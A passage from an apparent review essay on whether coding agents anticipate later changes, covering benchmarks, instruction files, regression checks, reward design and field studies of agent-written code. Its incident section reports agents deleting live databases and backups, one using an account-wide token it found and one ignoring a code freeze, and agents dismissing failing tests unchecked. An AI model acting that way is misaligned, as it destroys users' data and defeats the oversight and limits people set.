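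"Passing the tests" also means different things in the two studies. SWE-Maintain's earlier tests check the particular behaviour somebody had just asked for. If an agent gets an error type wrong and one of these tests covers it, that counts as an inherited test failure. CodeThread uses the project's existing tests, which may barely cover the functions the agent rewrote. The same mistake could therefore count as an inherited failure in SWE-Maintain and as drift in CodeThread.

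The studies have no model in common. SWE-Maintain used newer ones, which may drift less or cope better with drift.

The projects also differed greatly in size. The median project in SWE-Maintain has 1,744 lines of Python, so an agent can read all of it, and the typical change affects one file and 17 lines. Three of the four models in CodeThread lost the most or nearly the most on SWE-bench Pro, which draws on large professional projects and whose fixes change about five files on average. In projects that large, an agent is less likely to read the function whose behaviour has changed.

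Both studies use selected cases. The 647 pairs in SWE-Maintain come from episodes in which the agent had done well so far, so they favour easier tasks and better agents. The comparison within those pairs is fair, but its result may not apply to harder work.

CodeThread discards any first step that happens to fix the later issue. This makes agents look worse, because their code in those cases was arguably better than the original. It also discards first steps that break existing behaviour, which makes agents look better. Patel and colleagues write that the filter keeps a "large majority" of tasks, but judging by their counts, it keeps about half (754 of 1,377 for MiniMax and 704 for GLM).

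Each study ran every condition only once. SWE-Maintain's first task shows roughly how large a difference chance can produce, but CodeThread has no comparable check. Differences of a few points for one model on one benchmark are therefore weak evidence, although the overall loss is harder to attribute to chance.

Finally, many of SWE-Maintain's inherited failures are weak evidence about the quality of agents' code. In 28% of the inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change, so the next task started without the earlier work. In another 26%, a name or a function's inputs were missing or didn't match the tests. CodeThread rules out both problems because it fixes the names and requires a working first step. But when Pan and colleagues looked only at failures in which the code ran and gave wrong results, agents' solve rate on new tasks was still 4.4 points lower on their own code.

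Code debt has little chance to build up in either CodeThread or SWE-Maintain. In CodeThread, the agent fills in functions whose names, inputs and places in the project are already fixed, so it makes few design decisions. SWE-Maintain leaves the design open but tests only three small changes in a row. The erosion that SlopCodeBench measured developed over up to eight large additions.

### Testing code debt directly

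A better test of code debt compares two versions of a project that behave the same but differ in structure. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, made six such pairs. For three, agents made a tidy project messier, for example by copying logic and merging small functions into large ones. For the other three, agents cleaned up a messy project. Both versions had to pass the same tests, or nearly the same tests if the clean-up had moved code.

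Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code. On the cleaner code, it used 7–8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

This suggests that messy code makes agents do more work without making them fail more often. It doesn't conflict with SWE-Maintain, where the interval for extra tokens reached 8%. But an agent that passes more than nine tests in ten has little room to show a difference in success. The token saving on cleaner code is also uncertain, since it appeared on 16 of the 27 main tasks and reversed on the other 11. On six control tasks, which should have shown no difference, the agent used 3.8% more input tokens on the cleaner version. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which makes the tool they used to measure cleanliness.

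Weaker models may be more sensitive to code structure. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) reports that medium-sized models broke a program's behaviour less often when they refactored code that scored well for maintainability. Claude Code showed no significant difference.

An experiment that separated all three explanations would give the same later task to the same agent, several times each, on four versions of a project:

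- the developers' code
- the agent's code as it stands
- the agent's code after somebody has repaired every failing earlier test
- the repaired code after somebody has also removed all differences in behaviour, leaving its structure alone

Any improvement from repairing the tests would measure how much inherited failures lower agents' performance. Any further improvement from matching the behaviour would measure the effect of drift. If agents still did worse than on the developers' code, the remaining gap would be due to code debt. The comparison would have to include large projects and use agent code built up over a long series of changes. The tests for the later task should also accept any behaviour that the task description allows, because tests based on the developers' code can fail an agent for a harmless difference.

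### When people extend the code

Code that suits an agent may not suit a person. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers find it harder to build on code written with AI help. In the first phase, 76 participants, most of them professionals, added a feature to a Java recipe website, about half of them using an AI assistant. In the second phase, 75 other developers each extended one of these solutions, assigned at random, without AI.

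Participants who extended AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for the rest. The difference was not statistically significant, and its interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the group with AI-assisted code. The two groups' code was about equally maintainable by the researchers' measure, and their tests covered the same share of it.

The study had 75 people in its second phase but needed 128 to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, so it can't rule out that AI help makes a difference. It also passed on only solutions that met the acceptance tests, so inherited test failures played little part. In that respect it resembles the part of SWE-Maintain in which agents' code did no harm.

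The participants worked in late 2024 and early 2025, mostly with GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. Borg and colleagues saw none of them hand the whole task to an autonomous agent, so people were still choosing most of the design.

In the closest study with agents, *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their files, and the others used a chatbot that offered only short, general examples. All of them then extended their own games with only the chatbot.

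The agent's users built better first versions but did much worse on questions about their own code. They extended it slightly more successfully, but that advantage reversed after Balepur and colleagues accounted for how complete the first version was. This result may not carry over to real teams, where the next developer usually hasn't seen the code before, whether a person or an agent wrote it. Patel and colleagues considered having people extend the agents' code in CodeThread, but that would have required recruiting many developers.

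## Ways to make agents take account of later changes

The right remedy depends on why an agent's earlier work causes problems later. Fixing inherited test failures requires better checks before an agent finishes a change, while reducing code debt requires better design choices at the start. Developers and researchers have tried prompts, instruction files, regression checks and new training methods. In controlled experiments, some prompts made code tidier and one tool reduced the number of broken tests, but none of the experiments showed that agents prepared for later requests.

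### Prompts for cleaner code and for planning

SlopCodeBench's standard prompt asks only for a program that satisfies the specification. Orlanski and colleagues compared it with two others. The "anti-slop" prompt asks for clean code and lists things to avoid, such as huge functions, long chains of `if` and `else`, abnormal error checks and variables used only once. The "plan-first" prompt tells the agent to plan what to implement, write the simple solution, make sure it is correct and then refactor.

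The erosion and verbosity scores below are averages over all checkpoints:

| Model | Prompt | Strict solve rate | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
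| GPT-5.4 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

The better prompts made the initial code much cleaner, lowering erosion by up to 62.3% and verbosity by up to 34.8%. But the code still got worse as the agents extended it, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt produced code that was cleaner at the end than at the start. With only three models, it is hard to tell whether this was more than chance.

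The strict solve rate fell by an average of 2.4 points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with plan-first, and the two prompts raised costs by an average of 12.1%. GPT-5.5 fell the most, from 29 solved checkpoints out of 196 to 18 with the anti-slop prompt and 16 with plan-first. One possible reason is that both prompts warn against extra defensive checks, and an agent that follows this warning too strictly may leave out error handling that the hidden tests require. Orlanski and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

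Even without counting earlier tests, the solve rate fell for two of the three models under both prompts. If tidier code were much easier to extend, the agents should have solved more of the later checkpoints. The result doesn't rule out a benefit from cleaner structure, because the prompts may have harmed later work in other ways.

The experiment is also a poor test of planning. The plan-first prompt repeats most of the anti-slop list, so any improvement in the code may come from the list. The plan covers only the current specification, and from the second checkpoint on, the anti-slop prompt instructs the agent to focus only on the new features. A prompt meant to improve foresight would instruct the agent to identify which decisions are likely to change, as Parnas recommended.

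### Instruction files in the repository

An instruction file gives the agent the same guidance in every session. Developers keep it in the repository, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and most coding agents read it before they start. It can make the agent aware of facts about the project that the code doesn't show, for example that all amounts are in cents or that an accountant's script reads prices every night.

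In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to projects with and without such files. They built a scale called RAMP (Repository AI Maturity Profile) from 441 private company repositories. It runs from no AI configuration, through rules and coding standards, to files that define specialised agents and coordinate several of them. They then applied the scale to 509 open-source projects that had adopted coding agents.

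Their main comparison covers the projects where an agent was the first AI tool, about 210 without instruction files and 180 with them. For each group, they estimated how much the code changed after the first pull request by an agent, relative to similar projects that hadn't adopted one:

| Measure | Without files | With files |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +52.7% | +26.7% |
| Warnings from static analysis | +24.1% | +14.0% |
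| Share of duplicated lines | +15.4% | +14.2% |
| Commits per month | +37.6% | +27.5% |
| Lines added per month | +48.1% | +68.7% |

Complexity rose about half as much in the projects with instruction files, even though they gained more new code. But this doesn't show that the files caused the difference. Only 3.8% of these projects had a file before the month they adopted the agent, so in nearly all of them the agent's first changes can't have benefited from earlier instructions. Teams that write such files may also review code more carefully or use better models. Their projects were already more popular, with a median of 174 GitHub stars compared with 55 for projects without files.

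Denisov-Blanch and colleagues point out that some teams may have added a file because their code was getting worse, in which case the study understates the benefit. They call their findings "hypothesis-generating". A rough calculation from the published standard errors, treating the two groups as independent, also suggests that chance alone would produce a complexity gap this large almost one time in five.

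Controlled tests have found that instruction files such as AGENTS.md have little or no effect on whether agents solve a task. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (*Evaluating AGENTS.md*, 2026) ran four agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects, with and without the files the projects' developers had written. These files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Files generated by a language model lowered it by 2% on the same tasks and by 0.5% on 300 SWE-bench tasks. Both decreases could also be chance. The generated files raised costs by 20–23%.

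The agents did follow the instructions in the files. For example, they used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which helps explain the extra cost. Repository overviews didn't help them reach the relevant files in fewer steps.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 17 tasks from three projects, in 288 runs. The agents had no instruction file, the whole file in their prompt, or a set of wiki pages they could look up:

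| Agent | No file | Whole file | Wiki pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

None of the differences was significant, but the experiment was small. Khatri estimates that it would have missed even a 30-point effect 43% of the time. The near misses are more informative, because most came from a lack of programming skill. In one, the task required refreshing a login token before it expired, but the agent only retried after a failure, a mistake the project's instruction file wouldn't have fixed.

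In one project, the opshin compiler, the file did change how Claude Code worked. It includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that warning in its prompt, the agent ran the full suite 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7 and took about a quarter less time. Khatri found this only after looking for an explanation of the timings, so it needs confirmation. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) also reports shorter runs and fewer output tokens with Codex.

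The controlled tests and RAMP measure different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Gloaguen and colleagues and Khatri scored one task at a time. If an instruction file stops an agent from mixing euros with cents, the benefit may appear only when somebody later adds support for yen, and their scores wouldn't measure it. RAMP followed projects for months but couldn't control which teams wrote instruction files. Researchers could combine the two approaches by running a chained benchmark with and without an instruction file.

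A file can also become wrong as the project changes. In the company repositories, developers never modified 73.8% of the configuration files after first committing them. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested three outdated lines. Agents followed an outdated test command almost every time and an outdated procedure in about two thirds of runs. They never followed an outdated code location, but none of the tasks needed it. Agents worked around the problems, so success rates didn't reflect the wasted effort.

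### Running the earlier tests before finishing

The simplest defence against regressions is to run every existing test before accepting a change, and to reject the change if a previously passing test fails. This targets inherited test failures, which Pan and colleagues found in two thirds of the code that agents left for later tasks. The rule works best if the scaffold enforces it, since the agents in FeatureArc usually dismissed failing tests as unrelated without checking. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) suggests that such checks matter even for the best agents. Weaker agents missed early requirements, while the strongest more often failed on corrections and regressions.

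For a project like opshin, running everything after each edit takes too long. TDAD (Test-Driven Agentic Development), a tool described by Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, picks out the tests that an edit is most likely to break:

1. It parses a Python project and builds a dependency graph that also includes the tests.
2. It connects tests to the code they exercise, mainly by name. For example, `test_price.py` probably tests `price.py`.
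3. It scores each test by how closely it is linked to the edited code.
4. It writes the result to a text file. A 20-line instruction tells the agent to fix the bug, search the file for related tests, run them and repair any failures.

The score combines a weight for the type of link with a measure of confidence in it:

score = 0.7 × weight + 0.3 × confidence

In the billing library, a direct test of `price` would score 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 1.0, or about 0.97. A test of the invoice page, which calls `price`, would score 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.56, or about 0.66. A test that only imports the file would score about 0.49. Alonso and colleagues chose these weights by judgement and then had an agent tune them.

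They tested TDAD on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model running on consumer hardware. They also tried a prompt that told the agent to write tests first but not which existing tests to check:

| Measure | Plain prompt | Tests-first prompt | TDAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks resolved | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Tasks with a submitted change | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Earlier tests broken | 562 | 799 | 155 |
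| Share of earlier tests broken | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Share of changes that broke a test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Alonso and colleagues emphasise the 70% fall in the share of broken tests, from 6.08% to 1.82%, but nearly all of it comes from two tasks in the astronomy library Astropy. With the plain prompt, the agent broke all 322 earlier tests in one and all 80 in the other. With TDAD, it broke 12 in the first and submitted no change for the second. On the other 98 tasks, it broke 160 tests with the plain prompt and 143 with TDAD, and the share of changes that broke at least one test didn't fall. TDAD may therefore prevent occasional changes that break many tests at once, but there is little evidence that it makes ordinary regressions less common.

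The evidence that tests-first instructions do harm is just as fragile. Three tasks account for 603 of the 799 broken tests, and the agent had submitted nothing for two of those tasks when given the plain prompt.

In a second experiment, with a different small model and 25 tasks, TDAD raised the number of resolved tasks from six to eight. No existing tests broke, with or without it. Neither experiment included an agent that had to run the full test suite, so the experiments don't show how much protection a project loses by running only selected tests.

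### Rewarding a model for later results

Reinforcement learning for coding usually rewards a model for the current task alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the basic loop:

1. Choose a programming task that comes with tests.
2. Have the model attempt it.
3. Run the tests and calculate the reward, r = tests passed / total tests.
4. Adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.
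5. Repeat with thousands of tasks.

In step 4, a common method called GRPO compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose one attempt makes `price` return a bare number and another makes it return an amount with its currency. If both pass the tests, both get a reward of 1, so the reward does not favour either.

Several studies from 2026 improve the reward within one task. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves the state of the project during a long attempt, which a small error can ruin, and lets the model resume or branch from the saved points. Trained this way, Qwen3.8-27B scored 13.9 points higher on three benchmarks of long coding tasks than with standard GRPO, and each training step took 39.5% less time.

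*SWE-MILE* (2026) gives credit to individual steps. It tracks how much of the relevant code the agent has explored and runs checks in the background to see how close the code is to working. Each step earns the change in these measures, so a step that breaks something can lose credit. *WEAVE* (2026) rewards a whole attempt with a formula that includes regressions:

R = a × F + b × G + c × S − d × B

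F is the share of functional tests that pass, G gives credit for partial progress that respects the dependencies between parts of the task, S is 1 if the whole task succeeds and 0 otherwise, and B is a penalty for breaking tests that used to pass. The researchers choose the weights a, b, c and d. The reward penalises damage to existing behaviour, but code that represents an amount as a bare number could still earn the same reward as code that includes the currency.

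*Connect the Dots* (2026) comes closest to rewarding foresight across tasks. It trains an agent on a series of tasks in the same environment. The agent condenses its experience into notes along the way, and each stage earns credit for the rewards that follow as well as its own. Notes that help with later tasks therefore earn more. There appears to be no published study that rewards a model in this way for how later changes to the same codebase turn out, but the calculation would be similar:

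1. The model makes the first change, and tests give it a reward r₁.
2. Agents make two more changes to the resulting code, with rewards r₂ and r₃.
3. The first change receives a total of G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later results less weight.
4. Training reinforces first changes whose totals are above the average for that task.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and both versions of `price` earn 1 at first. If the two later changes earn 0.4 and 0.5 with the bare number, the total for that version is 1 + 0.36 + 0.405, or about 1.77. If they earn 0.9 and 0.8 with the currency type, the total is 1 + 0.81 + 0.648, or about 2.46. The currency type's total is about 0.35 above the average of the two, so training would favour it.

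These rewards are invented, and real ones would be much noisier. A later change can fail because of the first agent's return type or because the second agent misread the request. If the better return type raised the next change's chance of success from 50% to 60%, researchers would need nearly 400 runs on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Training can average over many different tasks, but each result is still weak evidence about the choice that preceded it.

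The first change also contains many choices, and the total credits them all equally. If the agent picked a good return type and a confusing function name in the same edit, training would reinforce both. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists this as an open problem for agents that build whole repositories, where the final result depends on a long series of decisions.

Researchers could reduce the noise by borrowing SPROUT's idea of saved states. They would save the project after each attempt at the first change, have several agents attempt the same next request from each saved state, and average the results. Eight first attempts with five agents extending each would take 48 runs instead of eight, and each further change in the chain would add more.

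The choice of later requests also affects what the model learns. If every billing project in training eventually needs foreign currencies, the model could learn to add a currency type everywhere. To learn to anticipate changes, it would need projects that contain evidence about later requests, including some where the simple version is the right one.

Two other methods use earlier signals as a stand-in for later maintenance effort. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) describes a system in which a grading agent inspects the attempts that pass the tests and ranks them, looking for problems such as needless complexity and weakened validation. The better attempts get more credit. The trained agent used fewer turns and tokens than one trained with a plain pass-or-fail reward. The ranking is still a guess about which code will be easier to maintain.

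*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company behind the code editor Cursor trains its coding model on the reactions of real users. The company releases versions of the model, observes how users respond and turns those responses into rewards. Users may notice maintenance problems that tests miss, but someone who struggles to add support for a new currency, such as yen, may not connect the trouble with an edit that an agent made a month earlier.

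### Preventing damage and catching it afterwards

Methods that improve foresight can help before an agent changes any code and where no test exists. CodePlan and katIA predict what else a single edit will affect, and an instruction file can warn about a dependency that no tool could find. But predictions can be wrong, and a warning helps only if somebody wrote it and kept it up to date.

Regression checks can catch problems that no one predicted, such as the checkout now charging €5.11. For small projects they are probably the better first step, because agents in SWE-Maintain did about as well on their own code as on the developers' once the earlier tests passed. But by the time a check runs, the agent has already chosen a design, and a passing test doesn't show whether that design will make the next change difficult.

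Impact analysis and TDAD can both miss behavioural drift, which Patel and colleagues found in agent-written code that passed every existing test. Impact analysis might list the callers of `price` without showing that it now returns zero for a missing product, and TDAD can only choose among existing tests. Developers could catch some drift by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and reviewing every difference, but they could catch the change to `price` only if the inputs included a missing product.

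The accountant's script is harder to protect because neither dependency analysis nor the project's tests cover it. If the people who write the instruction file don't know the script exists, the agent has no way to learn about it.

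## What limited foresight means for unsupervised work on real projects

An agent's bad change affects only a score in a benchmark, but in a real project it can reach users, often before anyone has read it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. Field studies suggest that agents' changes need fixing somewhat more often than people's, and a few agents have deleted live systems. How much these risks should limit what agents do alone depends largely on whether somebody can undo the damage.

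### Fixes that follow merged changes

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents in popular open-source repositories and compared them with 5,044 by people. They looked for later pull requests that repaired the original change:

1. They collected every fix that merged in the same repository within 30 days and edited at least one of the same files.
2. Two of them read 50 of the resulting pairs and labelled whether the later change fixed something that the earlier one had introduced.
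3. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the other 4,716 pairs. When one of the researchers checked a sample of its answers, 90% of the fixes it had accepted were genuine.

During the period covered for both groups, 3.68% of agents' merges needed a fix (74 of 2,012), compared with 2.34% of people's (95 of 4,063). That is about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merges. Within the same repositories, an agent's merge had 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix (interval 1.10 to 2.39). The agent that made the faulty merge also opened the fix in 69.6% of cases, though this doesn't show who noticed the fault.

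The comparison adjusts for the repository but not for the task, and teams may give agents different work than they give people. Lighter review before merging would also leave more faults to fix afterwards, however well the agent planned ahead. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the agents were much weaker than today's.

The method also mainly finds faults that appear quickly. Half of the fixes arrived within a week, and the researchers looked only at the first 30 days and only in files that the first change had touched. If an agent edited only `price` and somebody later repaired the accountant's script, the repair wouldn't count. The extra work of adding yen to a library that returns bare numbers wouldn't count either, because it isn't a fix. The ratio of 1.62 is therefore better evidence about ordinary mistakes than about the planning horizon across tasks.

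### Issues that stay in the code

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, followed changes for longer. They collected 302,579 commits from 6,299 repositories, all with one of five AI tools named in the commit record. They ran static analysis on each edited file before and after the commit, and counted a new issue only if it was on a line the commit had changed. Then they checked whether each new issue was still in the latest version of the project.

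The commits introduced 484,366 issues, although only 9.1% of commits introduced any. Most issues (89.3%) were "code smells", such as unused variables or code that catches every error and ignores it. Of the issues the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the code.

The share of issues still present varied little with age, at 22.8% for those more than nine months old and 21.3% for those less than three months old. If developers cleaned up steadily, fewer of the old issues should survive. Developers may remove most issues early and leave the rest, but this is only a guess because the old and new issues come from different mixes of projects and tools. Deleting a whole file also counts as removing its issues.

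Liu and colleagues had no human baseline, and they considered a reliable one hard to build because developers often use AI without leaving a trace. Their results therefore can't show that AI tools leave more problems behind than people do. The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed.

Some of the mistakes show poor project-level awareness. In librealsense, Intel's software for depth cameras, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant. The program failed when it reached that line, and a maintainer fixed the error three weeks later. Undefined names made up 23,856 of the 28,931 errors that could stop a program from running. However, all of those errors came from just 1,650 commits, about 0.5% of the total.

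### Whether developers review less carefully

These problems would get worse if developers came to trust agents and stopped checking their work. Awan (2026) looked for signs of this among 669 developers in 103 repositories, before and after agents began contributing. Awan also followed 228 developers in repositories without agent activity to account for general trends.

Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in the repositories without agents, so Awan attributes this to wider changes in how people develop software. The clearest effect of agents was 76.8% longer pull request descriptions. Testing improved a little, and developers put in as much coding effort as before.

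Developers in the comparison group may have used AI assistants that the data didn't record. If so, AI could have made review less strict in both groups, and comparing them would not reveal that effect. *Habituation at the Gate*, another 2026 study, reports rising approval and declining scrutiny of agents' code, but a trend among agents' pull requests doesn't by itself show that agents caused it.

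Some projects are stricter with agents than with people. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined five repositories where maintainers merged 41% of pull requests from agents and 80% of those from people. For pull requests that nobody had formally approved, the rates were 12% and 61%.

### Three incidents

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, networks and databases. Terraform keeps a "state file" listing what it manages, and its `destroy` command deletes everything on the list. Grigorev (2026), in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes what followed:

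1. The state file was on his old computer, so Terraform on the new one found nothing on record and began to create everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it.
2. He asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, which it began to do with AWS's own command-line tool.
3. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer for comparison. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live system of his course platform, DataTalks.Club.
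4. The agent announced that `terraform destroy` would be "cleaner and simpler" and ran it.

The command deleted the live database and its automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of students' work. AWS found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the data 24 hours later. The agent had earlier advised him to keep the new site separate from the existing setup, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5–10 a month. The agent gave good advice about the system's overall structure but later missed how replacing one file would change what its next command did.

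The second incident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. An agent in the code editor Cursor found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. According to the founder's account in 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, this erased the live database and every backup on the volume.

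According to the hosting company, Railway (2026), the agent was able to delete the data because it had found a long-lived access token on the developer's machine that covered the whole account. Railway's website let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the agent sent its request to an older programming interface that deleted data immediately. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, reports that the company recovered the data and gave the interface the same 48-hour delay.

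The cause of the third incident is disputed. In December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending on AWS, stopped working in one region for 13 hours. According to a Financial Times report cited by Reuters, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames "misconfigured access controls" and says the same could have happened with any tool or a manual change. A senior AWS employee, quoted by The Decoder from the same report, called two such outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

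### Missing foresight and excessive permissions

Each incident needed both a bad prediction and the power to act on it:

| Incident | What the agent needed to foresee | What allowed the damage |
|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | The old state file listed the live database | Permission to run `destroy` on live systems |
| PocketOS | The volume held live data and its backups | A token for the whole account |
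| Cost Explorer, as reported | Customers would lose the service during the rebuild | A misconfigured role |

Either better foresight or narrower permissions would probably have prevented each incident. Amazon is therefore right that access was a cause, but poor foresight may have been another. Permissions are usually easier to fix, because a company can withdraw a token in a minute without understanding why an agent misused it.

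An agent allowed to edit only `price` can still corrupt the accountant's records through a permitted edit. To prevent that, the agent, a reviewer or the person who wrote the instructions has to foresee the effect.

Instructions alone may not hold an agent back. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit had deleted a live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The agent could have avoided this without predicting anything if it had obeyed the freeze or if a technical lock had enforced it.

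All of these deletions did their damage almost immediately, so they are evidence of poor foresight within a task. They don't show how often an agent's design choices cause trouble months later. They also don't show how common accidental deletions are, because news organisations rarely report cases where an agent asked before deleting something.

### The argument for tying autonomy to foresight

Autonomy here means how much an agent may do before a person checks its work. The case for making it depend on foresight has four premises:

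1. Some effects of a change appear only after later changes.
2. Tests miss some of these effects.
3. Less supervision removes a chance to notice them.
4. Nobody can fully undo some of them.

If all four are true, an agent that foresees little can do lasting harm before anyone notices, so it should do less unsupervised work than an agent that foresees more.

An agent's edits can have delayed effects. In one SWE-Maintain case, an edit passed its own tests and those of the next task, then broke the third task. How often this happens in real projects is unknown. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues stopped after 30 days, and the static analysis that Liu and colleagues used doesn't detect poor architecture.

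The evidence that tests miss problems is stronger. Agents in CodeThread changed how code handled errors without failing any existing test. *Merged, Not Measured* reports that the tests developers merged with agents' performance fixes mostly pass on the unfixed code too, so they wouldn't catch a later change that brought the slowness back. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, cites a METR study in which human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that a well-known benchmark had passed. Better tests would catch more of these problems, but they can't check code against requests that nobody has made yet.

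The premise about supervision is the weakest, because a reviewer may still miss the problem. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which developers found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review and sometimes treated passing tests as proof that it was correct. The data from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues doesn't settle whether review helps. Across all repositories, merges that later needed a fix had received slightly less review, but within a repository, merges with more review comments were more likely to need a fix, probably because difficult changes attract more comments.

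Grigorev stopped Terraform that evening when he saw it creating resources that already existed, but then let the `destroy` command run because the agent's reason for using it sounded logical. Supervision helps when the person sees something that reveals the problem. A list of everything the command was about to delete might well have revealed this one.

Whether a change can be undone varies more than the argument suggests:

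| What the agent changed | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Code inside the project | Restore the earlier version | Later changes that relied on the new code |
| Data | Restore a backup | Gaps since the backup, and decisions based on wrong figures |
| A published interface | Bring back the old behaviour | Outside programs that have adapted to the new one |
| Security | Close the hole and replace passwords | Data that an intruder has already copied |

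The argument therefore supports limits on particular kinds of change better than it supports one level of autonomy for everything an agent does. An agent with little foresight can safely try ten versions of a page layout on a private copy of a website. The same agent shouldn't alone decide what format to store ten years of invoices in. (Foresight is no guarantee of safety either, since it would also help a system with bad aims.)

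### People also break things

People cause outages too. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that some of the November 2026 failures came from IT teams rushing to fix security flaws that AI had found. Microsoft's email service was down for most of a day that same month. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, summarises Microsoft's explanation that a July fix contained a bug that made servers lock up under a certain kind of load, and that the bug went unnoticed for more than three months. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage.

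In the field data, people's merges also needed fixes, at a rate not far below the agents'. A fair standard would therefore compare agents with people on similar work with similar review, rather than demand perfect foresight from agents alone.

But companies also limit what people may do alone. They ask for a second reviewer, and they don't give a new employee the power to delete the main database. After the Cost Explorer incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Treating agents the same way would mean giving them similar limits.

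Agents can also make far more changes than people. Suppose a team's developers merge 100 changes a month. At the rate the field study found for people, two or three would need a fix within 30 days. If the team lets agents merge 500 a month, about 18 would need one at the agents' rate. Most of that rise comes from the volume, so the team would need much more capacity for repairs even if agents' changes needed fixes no more often than people's.

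When a developer leaves, a colleague who worked alongside them can often take over their code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues point out that if an agent writes a faulty change and then repairs it alone, no person gains that experience with the code.

### Undoing and rewriting are becoming cheap

Foresight arguably matters less when mistakes are easy to correct. Version control already lets a developer restore yesterday's code with one command. If an agent can also rewrite a badly designed module in an hour, a company has less reason to pay for a good design in advance. Agents already do most of the repairs to their own merged code, and their commits remove about as many code smells as they add.

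This reply is often right for code inside a project. An agent doesn't need to foresee every future request for a web page that it can rebuild from a short description. Demanding that foresight could even do harm by encouraging agents to write the forty sets of rounding rules that no customer needs.

Code gets harder to undo as other changes build on it. A developer can easily reverse the edit to `price` on the day it merges. A month later, reversing it would break all the refund and discount code written in the meantime that treats `price` as a bare number of euros.

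Rewriting code can also silently lose behaviour that nobody described or tested, as happened with some of the rewritten functions in CodeThread.

Whether lost data can be recovered depends on preparation. Railway's 48-hour delay made a class of deletions reversible, whether a person or an agent requests them. Grigorev now restores a backup every night to check that it works, and keeps other copies outside Terraform's control. These measures don't help when data is wrong rather than missing. If the accountant's script records wrong prices for a month, every backup from that month contains the error, and the company may already have filed a tax return based on those prices.

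Changes to published interfaces are even harder to undo. If other companies have rewritten their programs to expect euros from the billing library, switching it back to cents would break those programs a second time, however easy the library is to rewrite. The library's owner may not know who those companies are.

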